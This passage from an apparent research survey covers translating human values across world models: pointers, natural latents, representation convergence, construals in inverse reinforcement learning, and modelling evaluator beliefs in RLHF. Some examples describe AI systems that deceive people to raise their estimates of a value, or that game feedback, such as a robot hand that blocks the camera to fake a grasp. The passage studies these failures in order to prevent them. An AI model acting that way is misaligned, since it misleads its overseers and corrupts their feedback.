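A commenter on the Arbital page replies that this difficulty comes from writing definitions by hand. The commenter argues that a system that learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could use the same method again after its model of physics changed. The reply fits current AI systems fairly well, since their designers train them rather than write goals in terms of atoms. Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes how fairly simple training might produce a system that values diamonds. In *contra shard theory in the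 context of the diamond maximizer* (2022), Nate Soares expects such training to produce goals about glittering things or stones cut in a certain style instead. Turner agrees that this is one of the main ways the plan could fail, but thinks simple changes to the training could plausibly prevent it. Training removes the need to write a definition, but it is still uncertain which concept the system will learn.

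A map that makes good predictions can still miss what people care about. The utility function $U$ doesn't appear in the quantity that de Blanc minimizes, so his method penalizes a mistranslation that ruins the goal no more than a harmless one with the same effect on predictions. Suppose two sedated patients show almost the same readings on every monitor, but only one of them is in pain. A map that treats their states as the same loses very little predictive accuracy, but it no longer distinguishes the patient who is in pain from the one who isn't.

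In the extreme case, two old states have the same readings and play the same part in the model, such as a sealed vault holding a diamond and one holding a glass copy. Swapping them in both maps exchanges their utilities but leaves the total divergence unchanged, so the two translations fit equally well, like Putnam's shuffled interpretations. Giving more weight to errors that change $U$ would help preserve the distinctions the designers had already drawn, but it could not settle the status of carbon-14, for which $U$ never had a value.

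### People value things in their own models

So far, both models have belonged to the same agent, but the old model can also be a person's and the new one an AI system's. John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that the things people value are mostly latent variables in their own models of the world. People infer trees, cars and other people from patterns of light and sound. Someone who wants a friend to be happy, and not just to look happy, cares about something they never observe directly.

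Wentworth imagines a person as an ideal reasoner who chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected utility, $E[u(Z) \mid a]$, where $Z$ stands for latent variables in the person's model. A helper should increase $u(Z)$ itself rather than the person's estimate of it, which the helper could increase by deceiving them. Such deception can happen even if nobody intends it. Suppose an AI system shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They give low ranks to worlds where the news shows mass graves, but they don't notice the killings in worlds where the news doesn't report them. The system could conclude that people want mass killings to stay out of the news.

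Asking people to rank the system's actions instead would require them to foresee the consequences. Some actions might not fit into their model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fit into a premodern person's. Watching what people do is not enough either, because people can value things their choices never reveal, such as the happiness of a stranger they will never meet or affect.

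The "pointers problem" is to work out which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means here. If a system uses the person's model, its predictions may be wrong, but if it uses its own, the things the person values may not be defined. Wentworth thinks some concepts do have counterparts. Examining one tree tells you something about other trees, so even an alien with a very different model would have reason to notice the pattern. A later theorem about natural latents gives conditions under which a variable in one model must also exist in another. But people can also care about things that probably correspond to nothing, as when someone wants ghosts to be happy.

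### Alignment as translation

Wentworth also describes the problem as translating between two languages, the person's ontology and the system's. The system would map its own states to the person's and then apply the person's utility function, which is again $U \circ \phi$ in de Blanc's notation. Vanessa Kosoy points out the connection to de Blanc in a review posted under Wentworth's essay, and suggests building in the map before the system learns anything. The designers would fix a loose model containing the things that people value, and the system would consider only hypotheses that come with a map into this model, so every hypothesis would have a defined utility. The fixed model would have to be loose enough to fit whatever the system discovers, or the system could end up like AIXI-atomic, forcing an unfamiliar world into familiar terms.

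The comparison with translation also reveals a circular problem. To translate people's wishes faithfully, a system must first understand what they mean by a faithful translation, which is itself a human concept. Examples of good translations do not fully solve this, because they will fit several standards for a good translation.

Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, objects that a good translation may not exist. If none does, a system that uses the best available translation will act on a bad one, when it would be better to recognize the failure. De Blanc's method has this weakness because it always picks the map with the smallest divergence, even when that divergence is large.

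Demski's example is depression. Many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another, as poor sleep and exhaustion might, though people talk about it as a single underlying condition. Suppose an AI system models all of these problems and their connections but has no variable for "depression", and people cannot follow its more detailed account. The system would treat them less well than it could if it adopted their cruder model, and it would be pursuing the wrong goal if it aimed to make them believe that depression had gone.

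### Rescuing a value from a false picture

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, also by Yudkowsky, offers a default rule for such cases, which is that people who discover that something they value consists of something else should value that in the same way. For example, people who value warmth for its own sake might learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles, and that no separate ingredient called heat exists. Under this rule, they would accept that heat was always this motion and go on preferring warm summers to cold winters, rather than decide that they have nothing left to value.

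Arbital presents this as advice, because neither the facts nor consistency requires it. An agent that has stopped caring about warmth is consistent, and so is one that values the motion of particles. The argument is meant for someone who has not yet chosen between the two, and it works only if that person finds it more sensible to keep the value than to lose it.

The rule is harder to apply when the old concept covered several things. People who valued the "heat" of both fires and chilli peppers would have to decide whether both still matter once they learned how different the two are. This breakdown of a concept under a new model is also known as model splintering. Looking for the closest match can also be a mistake. Scientists once explained heat as a fluid called caloric. Someone who valued caloric for its own sake could look for the most similar thing that exists, which might be electricity.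 Arbital suggests that they should instead go back to the feelings about warmth they had before adopting the theory, and attach those to the motion of particles. A method like de Blanc's could not make this correction, because it compares how the two models behave and uses no information about how people came to value something.

How far back people should go is an open question. Arbital notes that Christian beliefs about souls helped bring about opposition to slavery, so discarding every moral view with a doubtful premise in its history could discard some of the best ones. Demski raises a similar difficulty with the example of someone who justifies honesty, hard work and loyalty to family by saying that they make the ghosts of their ancestors happy. If this person learned that there are no ghosts, they could keep these values without the justification, keep only the values that never depended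 on ghosts, such as pleasure and beauty, or ask which of the others they would have held anyway. Demski argues that the person might not trust their own first reaction and would want help thinking it through, so a system should not treat that reaction as revealing their true values.

One commenter on Demski's essay doubts that much is at stake, because most of the person's values, such as wanting to protect their family, would not depend on a belief in ghosts. This seems right about ghosts, but the argument is less reassuring for concepts such as "person" and "happiness", because many values depend on them.

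### Whose model should the system use?

Demski (2018), in *Policy Alignment*, argues that a helpful system should choose actions by the person's beliefs as well as their values. The usual proposal is to choose the action with the highest expected value of the person's utility function $U_H$ under the system's probabilities $P_R$. Demski would use the person's probabilities $P_H$ instead. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if it works and −10 if it fails, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the system gives the plan a 90% chance of working, its expected value is 8. If the person gives it a 20% chance, its expected value is −6. Under the usual proposal the system would go ahead even if nobody had time to find out who was right, while under Demski's it would do nothing.

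Demski also argues that beliefs and values are hard to separate. Someone who ignores a possibility may think it very unlikely, or may not care what happens if it comes true, and their choices could be the same either way. A system that tries to keep the values and throw away the beliefs may mistake one for the other.

In the comments on *Policy Alignment*, Rohin Shah objects that a system that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket even if its owner, who doesn't know this, would rather it didn't. Demski replies that an owner who trusted the system's beliefs about lotteries would approve of the purchase, and that an owner with no reason to trust them would not want the system to act on them. Wei Dai thinks the answer depends on what probabilities are. If some probabilities are objectively correct, the system should use its greater intelligence to find them, but if probabilities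 partly express how much a person cares about each possible world, the system may need to use that person's probabilities.

The lottery example supports using a system's more accurate beliefs, but it does not show that the system should use its own concepts. The owner and the system agree on what a winning ticket is, so a better prediction helps the owner get what they wanted. People can similarly use a better model of the nucleus to learn that a crystal contains carbon-14, but not to decide whether the crystal counts as a diamond. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) rejects the assumption that preferences must assign a value to every possible physical arrangement of the universe. Without that assumption, people can value trees or friendship without having any preferences about particles, and a physical model's greater detail is no reason to define their preferences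 in its terms.

Still, people's concepts can be poor guides, and "depression" may be an example. Demski's later essay suggests that a system should use whatever models people believe would track the things they care about. For instance, a patient may trust a psychiatrist with an outstanding research record to judge the patient's depression more accurately than the patient can. By this standard, the system's estimates must track what people take to be the true state of things. Matching people's own estimates is not enough, because the system could do that by fooling them.

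This standard lets a system improve on human concepts with people's agreement, but people can trust the wrong expert or be talked into trust. Shah points out that if people approve of a plan only after the system has explained it, the system is aiming at a target it can manipulate.

Another commenter on *Policy Alignment* proposes a compromise in which the system pursues human values using its own beliefs but asks for clarification when its choice differs too much from what people would approve. In the example above, the gap between 8 and −6 would prompt a question. To notice the gap, the system must predict how people would judge the plan in their own terms. It therefore still needs a translation, but only one good enough to show when to ask.

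## When a concept in one model must also exist in another

We can translate a human concept into an AI system's terms only if the system's model contains enough information to reconstruct that concept. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when a model must contain this information. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, such as a person and an AI system, who predict the same observations but may explain them with different latent variables. The theorem identifies concepts of Alice's that must also exist in Bob's model, as long as Bob's latent variables explain everything that connects the observations.

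### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose a factory makes gloves in three sizes. The two gloves in a pair are always the same size, but their stitching flaws are unrelated. Alice and Bob treat a pair as two observations, the left glove $X_1$ and the right glove $X_2$.

A latent variable $\Lambda$ mediates between two observations if they are independent given its value:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$$

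Size mediates between the gloves, because someone who knows the size learns nothing more about the right glove by examining the left. A latent variable is redundant if each observation alone determines it, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Size is also redundant, because it can be determined from either glove. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent.

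Many variables have only one of the two properties. Size together with the left glove's flaws is a mediator but isn't redundant, because the right glove doesn't reveal the left one's flaws. "Small or not small" is redundant but isn't a mediator. If Bob knows only that a pair is not small, looking at the left glove still tells him whether the right one is medium or large.

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Let $\Lambda$ be a mediator and $\Lambda'$ a redundant variable. Once the value of $\Lambda$ is fixed, the observations are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But both equal $\Lambda'$, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. If $\Lambda'$ could still take one value with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the values computed from the two gloves would differ $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$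 of the time. Fixing $\Lambda$ therefore fixes $\Lambda'$, so $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$.

If Alice's concept is a natural latent, it is a function of Bob's latent variables, because her concept is redundant and his variables mediate by assumption. To prove the converse, Wentworth and Lorell let Bob use the left glove itself as his latent variable. The left glove is a mediator because once Bob knows everything about it, he can't learn anything more about it from the right one. He could equally use the right glove. If Alice can recover her concept from whichever glove Bob uses, it must be a function of each glove alone, which makes it redundant. So among concepts that mediate, the natural latents are exactly those with a guaranteed translation. If Bob's latent variable is also natural, each determines the other, and the two agents have the same concept under different labels.

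The converse applies only to concepts that mediate. As a commenter on *Natural Latents* points out, a constant is a function of anything Bob might use, but it explains nothing. The central theorem, however, does not require Alice's concept to mediate, so "small or not small" must be a function of Bob's latent variables even though it leaves out part of what the gloves share. A system's model is sure to contain a human concept if the concept is redundant and the system's latent variables mediate.

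### Coins, gases and dogs

Real concepts usually meet these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The redundancy error $\epsilon_{red}$ is the most uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that can remain after seeing one observation. The mediation error $\epsilon_{med}$ measures how far the observations are from being independent given $\Lambda$. The uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains once $\Lambda$ is known then has the bound

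$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$$

In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and records the median, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She considers every value of the coin's bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between the two batches exactly, and $\epsilon_{med} = 0$.

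The first batch's median is almost redundant, since the second batch nearly always has the same one. The exceptions occur when the coin is close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips locates the bias to within about 0.03, so the doubtful range runs from about 0.47 to 0.53 and covers 6% of the possible biases. Within that range, Carol has up to one bit of uncertainty about the median, which suggests an average of about 0.06 bits across all biases; the full calculation gives 0.058. The theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most $2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12$ bits of uncertainty about the median. Since the first batch determines its own median exactly, one of the two redundancy errors is zero, and the bound can be tightened to 0.058 bits. A normal approximation gives an actual uncertainty of about 0.04 bits.

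The median is not a natural latent, because it can account for at most one of the nearly four bits of information that the two batches carry about each other. An agent that thinks in terms of biases can therefore work out the median, but one that thinks only in medians can't recover the bias.

Temperature is a more intuitive example of a natural latent. Any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, which makes temperature redundant. Molecular motion is chaotic, so two distant chunks reveal almost nothing about each other beyond their temperature, which makes temperature a mediator. An AI system that modelled the gas with unfamiliar variables would still need variables from which we could calculate the temperature. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* applies the same reasoning to dogs. Two random groups of 1,000 dogs give similar estimates of the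 general properties of dogs, and are roughly independent given those properties.

### Where the guarantee can fail

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to the observations, and near agreement is not always enough. Wentworth and Lorell had described a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). A channel receives a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that it outputs a copy of them, while Bob is almost certain that it outputs unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about $2^{-50}$. Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart in Kullback–Leibler divergence, because 50 bits of evidence would persuade either of them that the other is right. But Alice's natural latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

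A commenter replies that Alice and Bob understand the world very differently in this example, and that people and language models probably don't differ in this way. This is plausible for everyday matters, but less reassuring for subjects in which a system predicts much better than people do. People have the most to gain from its help in those subjects.

Alice and Bob must also agree on at least one way to divide the world into separate observations. If Bob's first observation were the size of both gloves and his second were all their flaws, size would no longer be redundant, since the flaws don't reveal it. Alice and Bob may often be able to divide the world by space or time, as with chunks of gas. The dog example requires more agreement, because they can't form random groups of dogs unless they already agree on what counts as a dog.

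Bob can trivially meet the requirement that his latent variables explain every connection between the observations. Suppose he has no variable for size and predicts the right glove directly from the left. The left glove is then his mediator, and the theorem correctly implies that size is a function of it. But Alice has learned only that she could work out the size from Bob's raw data. A concept can "exist" in Bob's model in the sense that some calculation on his variables would produce it, even if Bob never performs that calculation or uses its result.

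Noise is a further difficulty. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) considers two yes-or-no observations that always match. If an independent coin flip replaces the second one just 1% of the time, they still share 0.955 bits of information, but nothing informative can be read from both with certainty. Exact natural latents are therefore rare. Its sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), derives an identity for how close an approximate one can come:

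$$I(\Lambda; X_1 \mid X_2) + I(\Lambda; X_2 \mid X_1) = I(\Lambda; X_1, X_2) - I(X_1; X_2) + I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The left side is the sum of what each observation reveals about the concept once the other is known. The right side is the information the concept carries beyond what the observations share, plus whatever the concept leaves unexplained.

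Suppose two reviewers each mark half of all events as harmful but disagree on 10% of events. Their marks share 0.531 bits of information per event. The simplest variable that fully explains their agreement carries 0.873 bits about the marks, so the left side is at least $0.873 - 0.531 = 0.342$ bits. Someone who sees only one reviewer's marks can't fully recover the concept behind both.

More data does not always remove this remainder. If Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls from the same biased die, combining the runs halves the variance of either one's estimate, so the other person's run adds about half a bit of information about the bias, however long the runs are. But a less complete concept can be much easier to share. In one of the post's examples, leaving 7% of the shared information unexplained reduces the remainder by 40%.

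### Harm and consent

Some kinds of harm leave highly redundant evidence. An X-ray, a limp and the patient's own account can each nearly establish whether someone has broken a leg. But "harm" also covers injuries that leave few traces. If someone secretly copies a person's medical records, a single computer log may be the only evidence, and nothing in the victim's behaviour would reveal it. A commenter on *Natural Latents* argues more generally that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining.

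Consent is probably harder. A signed form looks the same whether the signer understood it, misread it or signed under threat. A recording might reveal the threat, but the form would not, so consent is not redundant across the two. Consent also depends on rules that people disagree about. Two people could agree on every fact in the recording and still disagree about whether a 16-year-old can consent to the operation. Each person's version might be redundant, in which case a suitable system's model must contain enough to compute both, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

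A concept that fails the redundancy test may still have a translation, because the theorem concerns what Alice can guarantee for every possible Bob. A particular system might represent consent anyway, for example because the concept helps it predict what people will do.

### Knowing that a translation exists

Even when every condition holds, the theorem establishes only that a translation exists, not how to find one. Wentworth and Lorell write that agents who want to communicate must still do the hard work of discovering which words refer to which natural latents, over which parts of the world. In the comments, one of them adds that anyone trying to apply the result directly to large language models is probably very confused.

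The conditions suggest a partial check. A proposed translation of "size" is wrong if it gives different answers for the left and right gloves of the same pair. But a translation that gave the gloves' colour instead would pass if the gloves in each pair were always the same colour, so the check can't show that Alice has found the concept she wanted. She would still need examples or some other source of information.

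*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) offers a different formal account that deals more directly with communication. It treats an agent's experience and its concepts as pieces of information, each of which is determined by the others. Concepts compete to give the shortest description of new experience, and this shifts their boundaries, as when astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet. To pass on a concept, a speaker sends a small "seed", and the listener rebuilds the rest from their own experience. A few examples can teach "avocado" to someone familiar with fruit, but "horse" would need a long description in a culture that has never seen one. The method relies on the speaker and listener having similar experience and a shared procedure for rebuilding concepts. It also measures a description by the length of the shortest program that produces it. No program can compute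 that length in general, so any practical version would have to approximate it.

### Evidence that networks converge

Whether real systems share concepts is an empirical question, and Wentworth and Lorell think they largely do. They point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, that researchers find recognizable concepts inside neural networks, and that engineers can successfully merge different networks. They also cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

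Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to the vision model, and the ten captions most similar to the image's own caption according to the language model. The score is the average share of those ten images whose captions were also among the ten captions. Better language models matched vision models more closely. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks also resembled each other more.

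Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for this. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few tasks, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. Their mathematical argument assumes that each kind of data preserves all the relevant information about the world, which they admit is unrealistic. It is hard to see, for instance, how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". The score for vision and language models reached only 0.16 out of 1, which means that they shared fewer than two in ten neighbours.

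Later research has narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. Wide networks score above zero even on unrelated data, and deep ones offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled which image went with which caption and measured how much similarity remained. They tested 204 pairs of models with several measures, including centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall pattern of similarities. After the correction, the correlation between CKA and the models' language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are close together, but not on the distances between them.

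Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, objected that the nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 images are often not very similar. Two models may both pick a vehicle as the neighbour of a car because the collection contains nothing closer. With more images, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the share of neighbours common to vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

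Agreement between vision and language models stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories but arrange things differently within them. More detailed captions narrowed the difference, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Among the 55 language models Koepke and colleagues tested, recent ones with stronger reasoning matched vision models less closely than the earlier trend predicted.

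Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies disagree partly because they test for different kinds of similarity. Enlarging the collection brings the ten nearest neighbours closer to each image, so at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found comes from using a finer test. Shi and colleagues also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a trend when researchers search all the layers for the best match. When they compared fixed layers instead, corrected CKA scores still rose with the size of the language model. They therefore regard convergence in overall structure as an open question.

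*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the Platonic hypothesis until its supporters specify which kind of sameness they mean. Translating instructions probably requires a strict kind, because two models could agree that assault is more like theft than like gardening and still disagree about whether a painful medical treatment counts as harm.

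Similarity can also arise without learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models had a CKA similarity score of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so some of the resemblance must come from their shared architecture. The trained models were most similar in the layers that process the input, but this similarity did not extend to their reasoning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that a similarity score may reflect spurious correlations, and recommends studying what a representation does within the whole system.

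Networks could also converge with each other without converging with people. Most vision models make the same choice in the odd-one-out test with the fox, the starfish and the cat, and it differs from the one people make. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) tried to correct such differences. They trained a "teacher" model to imitate human judgements of similarity, then used what it had learned to adjust existing vision models. The adjusted models came closer to human judgements about both fine and broad distinctions, and they generalized better to unfamiliar kinds of images. This is good evidence that training can reduce the gap for visible objects without making a model less useful, but weaker evidence about concepts such as consent, which people can't judge by comparing pictures.

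### Concepts that people do not have

The gap may widen as systems become more capable. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an undated essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), considers which human concepts a system might replace with ones that predict better. It argues that replacement is unlikely for things people can see, such as dogs and chairs, because there may be no better way to recognize a dog than by the features people already use. It predicts alien concepts in physics and mathematics, where people also keep replacing their concepts with better ones, and in specialized activities, since nobody would invent the concept of a pawn without first wanting to play a game like chess.

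New concepts do not necessarily displace old ones. If a system's unfamiliar physics explains how the chunks of a gas are related, that physics must still determine the temperature, much as general relativity reproduces Newton's gravity under ordinary conditions. But the translation from alien concepts to human ones may be so complicated that nobody can find it. The guarantee that a translation exists also weakens where the system's predictions no longer agree with people's.

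Consent is more like a pawn than a dog, because it depends on rules that people made for their own purposes. Training on human writing still favors learning those rules, because they help a system predict what people write. But the system may instead learn a concept of what people would call consent, which differs from consent whenever someone has fooled them.

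## Inferring preferences from people who describe situations differently

An AI system can learn what people want by watching what they do or by asking them to rate its work. In both cases, people rely on their own understanding of the situation. A system that assumes they see what it sees will mistake their oversights for preferences. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person standing in a bike lane while waiting to cross a busy road. An observer who assumes the person has noticed the lane might conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them.

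### Planning with a simplified picture

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to goals. It describes a task by a reward function $R$, which scores what happens, and a transition function $T$, which gives the probability of each result of each action. After watching someone take actions $a_t$ in situations $s_t$, the learner computes how probable each reward function is:

$$P(R \mid \text{path}) \propto P(R) \prod_t \pi_{R,T}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

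Here $\pi_{R,T}(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a good but imperfect planner who wanted $R$ would choose action $a$ in situation $s$. The learner therefore favours goals that would make the person's actions sensible. But in this formula the person plans with $T$, the learner's own account of how the world works.

People usually plan with something simpler. A construal is the simplified version of a task that a person plans with, including only some of the available concepts and what follows from them. Someone whose construal includes the bike lane expects bicycles there and stands elsewhere. Leaving it out saves effort but can lead to bad choices. Rane and colleagues write the construal as a second transition function, $\tilde{T}$, and have the learner infer it together with the reward:

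$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \text{path}) \propto P(R, \tilde{T}) \prod_t \pi_{R,\tilde{T}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The learner can now consider that the person in the bike lane wants to stay safe but has not noticed the lane. A wish to be hit would also explain the behaviour, so the learner needs prior probabilities, $P(R, \tilde{T})$, that make an oversight more likely.

The paper's formal result, which it takes from earlier work by Viano and colleagues, limits how much a learner can lose by ignoring construals. Let $v_{\text{joint}}$ be the value, on the real task, of the behaviour it learns when it accounts for the construal, and $v_{\text{reward}}$ the value when it does not. Then

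$$|v_{\text{joint}} - v_{\text{reward}}| \le \frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \max_{s,a} \big\| T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a) \big\|_1$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and $|R|^{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward. The last term is the largest difference between the real task and the construal in the results of any one action. It ranges from 0, when every action has the same results in both, to 2, when some action has entirely different results in each.

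Rane and colleagues conclude that the risk grows quickly with the mismatch and with the weight on the future. With $|R|^{\max} = 1$ and a mismatch of 0.1, the upper limit on the loss is 9 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 990 for $\gamma = 0.99$. But an upper limit doesn't mean that any loss occurs, and this one soon stops being informative as the mismatch grows. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, total values lie between −10 and 10, so no two behaviours can differ by more than 20. The formula exceeds 20 once the mismatch passes about 0.22, and it gives 180 for a person who thinks an open door is locked, which is a mismatch of 2. The case for modelling construals therefore rests mainly on examples and experiments.

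### The bakery behind the unlocked building

In the paper's main example, Alice wants coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant and will walk any distance to reach it, but the bakery is in a closed courtyard. She could cut through a building, but she doesn't realize it is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will infer that she prefers the restaurant.

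Rane and colleagues turned this into mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and dark blue three-by-three blocks. Some blocks contain light blue "notches" that a walker can pass through. They simulated four walkers, one for each combination of favourite goal and construal. Two walkers understood the notches, and two treated every block as solid. Each walked through three mazes, producing 12 paths.

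The hard case was the walker who preferred pink and did not understand notches. This walker could see a way to the pink goal in only one maze and went to the yellow goal in the other two. The standard learner counted this as two choices for yellow and one for pink, and inferred with confidence that the walker preferred yellow. The learner that also inferred the construal correctly concluded that the walker preferred pink. Its inference allowed for the walker seeing no way to the pink goal in two of the mazes, in which case the visits to yellow were not evidence of preference and the only choice was for pink. For walkers who understood notches, the two learners did about equally well.

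A hundred people then watched replays of the same paths. For each walker, they said whether the walker knew about the notches and whether the walker preferred pink to yellow. The table shows how many identified the preference correctly.

| Walker | Preferred pink | Preferred yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Understood notches | 99% | 98% |
| Did not understand notches | 70% | 98% |

Most people therefore allowed for what the walker had failed to notice, though they too found the hard case more difficult. The peer-reviewed version of the paper (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2024) adds a test on the bottom row, which shows that the difference between people's answers about the two walkers is very unlikely to be due to chance. People's judgements also correlated more closely with those of the learner that modelled construals (0.97) than with those of the standard one (0.76), but each correlation is based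 on only four data points.

The instructions helped participants a good deal by explaining that notches can be hard to see, that a walker might not be paying attention to them, and that walkers always choose their favourite colour if they think they can reach it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can reason about a construal when told which one to consider, but weaker evidence that they would think of the right one themselves.

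The learner had the same help, because the researchers had programmed in the two possible construals. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless features and that a hard-coded list would not be enough. If a person might notice or miss each of 30 features, there are more than a billion possible construals.

The mazes also show that knowing someone's construal may not be enough to infer what they want. In two of the mazes, pink looked unreachable to the walkers who missed the notches, so they would have gone to yellow whichever goal they preferred. No method could have inferred their preference without the third maze.

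### When people rate what they think they saw

Most current systems learn less from watching people than from people's judgements of the system's own behaviour, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The same mistake can occur there. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the learner a model of what evaluators believe the system did, which it uses to interpret their feedback. One of their motivating cases is a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it looked to the evaluators as though it had succeeded.

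Their model describes each trajectory, meaning a complete course of behaviour, by how strongly it has each of the features that the person cares about. Let $t$ be the list of its true feature strengths, $b$ the list of strengths that the person believes it has, and $r$ the reward the person attaches to each feature. The trajectory's real value and the person's feedback are then

$$\text{value} = t \cdot r \qquad\qquad \text{feedback} = b \cdot r$$

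The dot stands for the inner product, which is the sum of each strength multiplied by its reward. Both formulas use the same rewards, so the person is mistaken about what happened but not about what they want.

Suppose we describe the robot hand with two features, "ball grasped" and "hand covers the ball on camera". Evaluators give 5 points when they believe the ball is grasped, and they believe this whenever the hand covers the ball on camera.

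| Trajectory | True strengths | Believed strengths | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real grasp | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 5 |
| Faked grasp | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 5 |
| Clear miss | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

A learner that assumes the evaluators see what it sees will match the feedback to the true strengths. It will infer from the faked grasp that covering the ball is worth 5, and from the real grasp that both features together are worth 5, so grasping must be worth nothing. The resulting rewards, (0, 5), fit all the data, but both values are wrong. More feedback of the same kind would only confirm them, and a robot trained on them would get no extra reward for touching the ball.

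A learner that uses the believed strengths can conclude only that the two rewards add up to 5. Every pair with that sum fits the feedback, including (5, 0), (3, 2) and (0, 5). All of these pairs give a real grasp a value of 5, but (5, 0) gives the faked grasp a value of 0 and (0, 5) gives it a value of 5. Modelling the evaluators' beliefs does not reveal what they want, but it lets the learner recognize its uncertainty instead of being confidently wrong.

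### What feedback cannot settle

The same reasoning works for any number of features. Suppose two lists of rewards, $r$ and $r'$, both fit all the feedback, and let $d = r - r'$ be the difference between them. Both must predict the same feedback for every trajectory, so

$$b \cdot r = b \cdot r' \quad\text{and therefore}\quad b \cdot d = 0$$

for every $b$. The values that they assign to a trajectory differ by $t \cdot d$. Feedback therefore can't settle any difference in rewards that cancels out in everything people believe, and this matters if the difference does not also cancel out in what really happens. In the example, $d = (5, -5)$. It cancels for the believed strengths, since $(1, 1) \cdot (5, -5) = 0$, but not for the faked grasp, since $(0, 1) \cdot (5, -5) = -5$.

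The ambiguity about values disappears when every $d$ that cancels for all the believed strengths also cancels for all the true ones. With finitely many features, this is equivalent to every true list of strengths being a weighted sum of believed lists. The faked grasp fails this test because (0, 1) is not a multiple of (1, 1). Now suppose some clips come from a side camera that shows the ball in the robot's grip with nothing covering it. The evaluators believe (1, 0) and give 5 points. Since $(0, 1) = (1, 1) - (1, 0)$, the learner can infer that a faked grasp is worth $5 - 5 = 0$ to the evaluators, although none of them has knowingly seen one.

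A learner can thus infer preferences from evaluators with false beliefs, but it needs to know what those beliefs are, and they need to be varied enough. For example, evaluators who watch a mirrored video will mistake every left turn for a right turn, but a learner that knows about the mirroring can recover their preferences exactly.

That knowledge may have to be precise. Suppose faked grasps look slightly odd, so evaluators think there is only an 80% chance that the ball is grasped and give each one 4 points. The believed strengths are now (0.8, 1), and the only rewards that fit are the correct ones, (5, 0). But the inferred rewards change a lot if the learner misjudges how suspicious the evaluators were.

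| Learner's estimate of the evaluators' belief in the faked grasp | Inferred rewards | Inferred value of a faked grasp |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | (3.33, 1.67) | 1.67 |
| 80% (correct) | (5, 0) | 0 |
| 90% | (10, −5) | −5 |

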